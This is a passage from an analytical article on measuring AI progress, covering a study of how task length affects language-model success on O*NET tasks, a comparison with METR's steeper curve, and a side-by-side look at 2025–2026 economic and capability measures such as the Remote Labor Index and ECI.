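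The researchers used GPT-4 to narrow 18,786 O*NET tasks to the 11,768 (63%) on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information. 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered the examples in no more than 700 words each.

The raters were US residents with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They rejected examples that seemed unrealistic, then scored five models' answers to each remaining example from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, and the researchers counted this as success. During quality control, the researchers threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and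 60,845 ratings.

Averaged over all 41 models, 60% of answers were usable as they stood, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The fitted curve for usable answers was:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes the task takes a person)

Here p is the chance of success. The curve gives 63% for a one-hour task, 57% for a ten-hour task and 50% for a hundred-hour task. At the average success rate, making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. When the researchers fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the slope was −1.08, four times as steep. With that slope, making a task ten times longer would lower the success rate from 60% to 34%.

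The leading models of 2025 outperformed those of 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount on tasks of every length, and the slope of the curve barely changed, from −0.27 to −0.28. Larger models outperformed smaller ones, but their advantage was greatest on short tasks and shrank as tasks got longer. The researchers suggest that doing long tasks well may require both a larger model and extra training in combining the parts.

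The slope also varied by occupation. In about half of the 22 job groups, longer tasks were measurably harder for AI, and in the rest, task length had no clear relation to difficulty. Average success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covers only the part of the job that involves text.

### Why the curve is flat

Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for the gap between their curve and METR's. METR's data include very short tasks that models almost always complete, but METR's slope was still −0.99 without them. Random errors in raters' estimates of task length would flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the gap. METR's focus on software doesn't seem to explain it either, since the slope for computer and mathematical jobs in Mertens and colleagues' study was −0.29.

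The researchers think the nature of the tasks matters more. Most of METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, have clear right answers. In the researchers' model of the curve, the slope depends on how many steps in a task rely on earlier ones. An AI that has to find a bug, fix it and run the program again can fail at each step, as in the 20-step project. Writing an answer of a few hundred words may involve far fewer dependent steps.

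This raises a doubt about the longer tasks in the study. Raters said that the examples in computer and mathematical jobs would take a person 20 hours on average, but each example was only about 150 words long and each answer at most 700. An answer that short can include little of what a programmer does in 20 hours. Some raters may have estimated the time for the whole job and then judged an answer that only outlined it. Mertens and colleagues note that the word limit may have lowered scores on long tasks, which would make the curve steeper. But raters could not find faults in work they never saw, so lenient judgments of long tasks remain a plausible reason for the flat curve.

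The Center for AI Safety found no fall in 2026 models' success on longer projects in the Remote Labor Index, which supports the flat curve in another setting. Agents worked with real files for up to 24 hours and had to deliver the complete product, so short answers cannot explain the result, though it is based on a small number of successes.

A flat curve is compatible with sudden progress. If a model suddenly became better at everything, the whole curve would shift up in one step, and success would still vary little with task length. To track progress over time, the researchers fitted a straight line (in log-odds) through the leading models from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, and separate estimates for each quarter fell close to it. This is good evidence that there was no large leap on text tasks in that period, but six quarters is a short record.

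The study has other limits. It used GPT-4 to select tasks on which language models were likely to help, so the results don't apply to the other 37% of the O*NET list. The models tested could not open files, use software or talk to anyone. The newest came out in August 2025, before the coding agents that may have driven the revenue boom of 2026. If the trend continues, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, but they call this an upper bound because computing power may grow more slowly.

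### Two speeds from one set of answers

The study's two figures for the pace of progress seem to conflict. Success rates rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year, which sounds moderate. But the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's estimate of a little over four months.

Both follow from the same curve. To find the doubling time, one divides the yearly improvement by the cost of doubling a task's length:

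doublings per year = yearly rise in log-odds / (slope × log₁₀ 2)

A rise from 60% to 70% in five quarters raises the log-odds of success by about 0.35 a year. On the study's flat curve, doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds by 0.08, so a year's improvement makes up for about 4.4 doublings, or one every 2.8 months, close to the published figure. With METR's steeper slope, each doubling would lower the log-odds by 0.33, and the same improvement would give one doubling in 11 months.

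A short doubling time can therefore mean either that models are improving quickly or that task length has little effect on success. Mertens and colleagues point out that if the curve were almost flat, a tiny improvement would produce an extremely short doubling time, so they prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates. By that measure, the models METR tested are improving faster than those in the study, even though their doubling time is longer. With a doubling time of 131 days and a slope of −1.08, their log-odds of success rise by about 0.9 a year, roughly two and a half times as much as in the study.

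### The measures side by side

The next table compares recent changes in four economic measures with ECI.

| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value | Did progress speed up? | Is the comparison like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval win-or-tie rate | 47.6% (September 2025) | 74% (February 2026) | Yes, until February 2026 | Mostly, but OpenAI has since moved to a different test |
| Remote Labor Index automation rate | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | Yes in points, only slightly in percentage growth | Same projects, but different software, time limits and budgets |
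| OpenAI and Anthropic combined run rate | $30 billion (January 2026) | about $131 billion (October 2026) | Yes | Partly, since the companies count cloud sales differently |
| US firms using AI | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) | Slightly | Yes, until the question changed in October 2026 |
| ECI, best model | 150 (August 2025) | 166 (September 2026) | No | Mostly, though Epoch revises scores |

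The Remote Labor Index shows the sharpest change. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking with 41.3%, or 99 of the 240 projects, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. The Center for AI Safety says the best score doubles every three months, which fits the rise from 2.5% a year earlier.

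Whether Fable 5.2 was a leap depends on the assumed trend, as it did for the *Great Eastern*. The best score had risen by about 19 points in the 11 months before Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.2 added another 20 in about seven weeks. That put Fable 5.2 roughly ten months ahead of a straight-line trend, but less than two months ahead of an exponential one. The exponential fits the record better so far, but it cannot last, because a score that doubles every three months would reach 100% in less than four months.

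Some of the gain may come from the price of running the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price for Fable 5.2 below its predecessor's and says the model generates output up to 30% faster. If the Center kept the $150 limit it set for Fable 5, the new model could do more work for the same money and in the same 24 hours. A client who pays by the project would benefit, but not all of the gain would reflect greater ability.

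ECI shows no such change. Epoch's straight line, fitted to leading models up to June 2026, predicted a best score of 165.3 for early September, and Lee reports 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which came out then. The index also has inconsistencies. Fable 5.1 has 164 in Lee's article but 166 in Mantell and Stewart's October update, a revision equal to nearly two months of progress at the usual pace. That is small compared with the changes in the Remote Labor Index's test conditions.

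A steady rise in ECI could produce accelerating success on hard projects, because ECI has no ceiling and success rates start near zero. Zvi Mowshowitz's rule of thumb in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* is that five points on Anthropic's version of the index roughly double the chance of success on a task. If this applied to Epoch's version of ECI and to the odds of success on the Remote Labor Index, a year's rise of 14 points would multiply the odds by about seven, and the automation rate would rise from 2.5% to about 15%. This calculation is crude, since projects differ in how sharply success rises with ability, but it suggests that steady progress could account for a rise to about 15% and not for the rise to 41.3%. The rest would have to come from better agent software, larger budgets, or abilities that ECI doesn't measure well.

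The Census survey of firms is the most consistent of the economic measures. The slight acceleration it shows in adoption could have happened without any new models, because adoption normally speeds up early in an S-curve.

The measures with the most consistent methods therefore show the least acceleration, and those whose methods changed show the most. Part of the acceleration may come from the changes in method, but the consistent measures may also be less sensitive. Asking firms a yes-or-no question about AI use cannot detect when a company that already uses AI gets a better model, and ECI's benchmarks contain few long projects with real files. Running Fable 5.2 and an older model such as Opus 4.8 on the Remote Labor Index with the same software and budget would help show whether changes in method explain part of the acceleration on that test.

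Even with a consistent index, it can take several models to tell a jump from an acceleration. A single model well above the old trend line fits both descriptions, and only later models show whether progress returns to the old pace. Anthropic previously reported a one-time jump on its own version of ECI. In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, it says that the scores are now "better modeled by a change of slope". It estimates that progress on the index is 1.88 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28).
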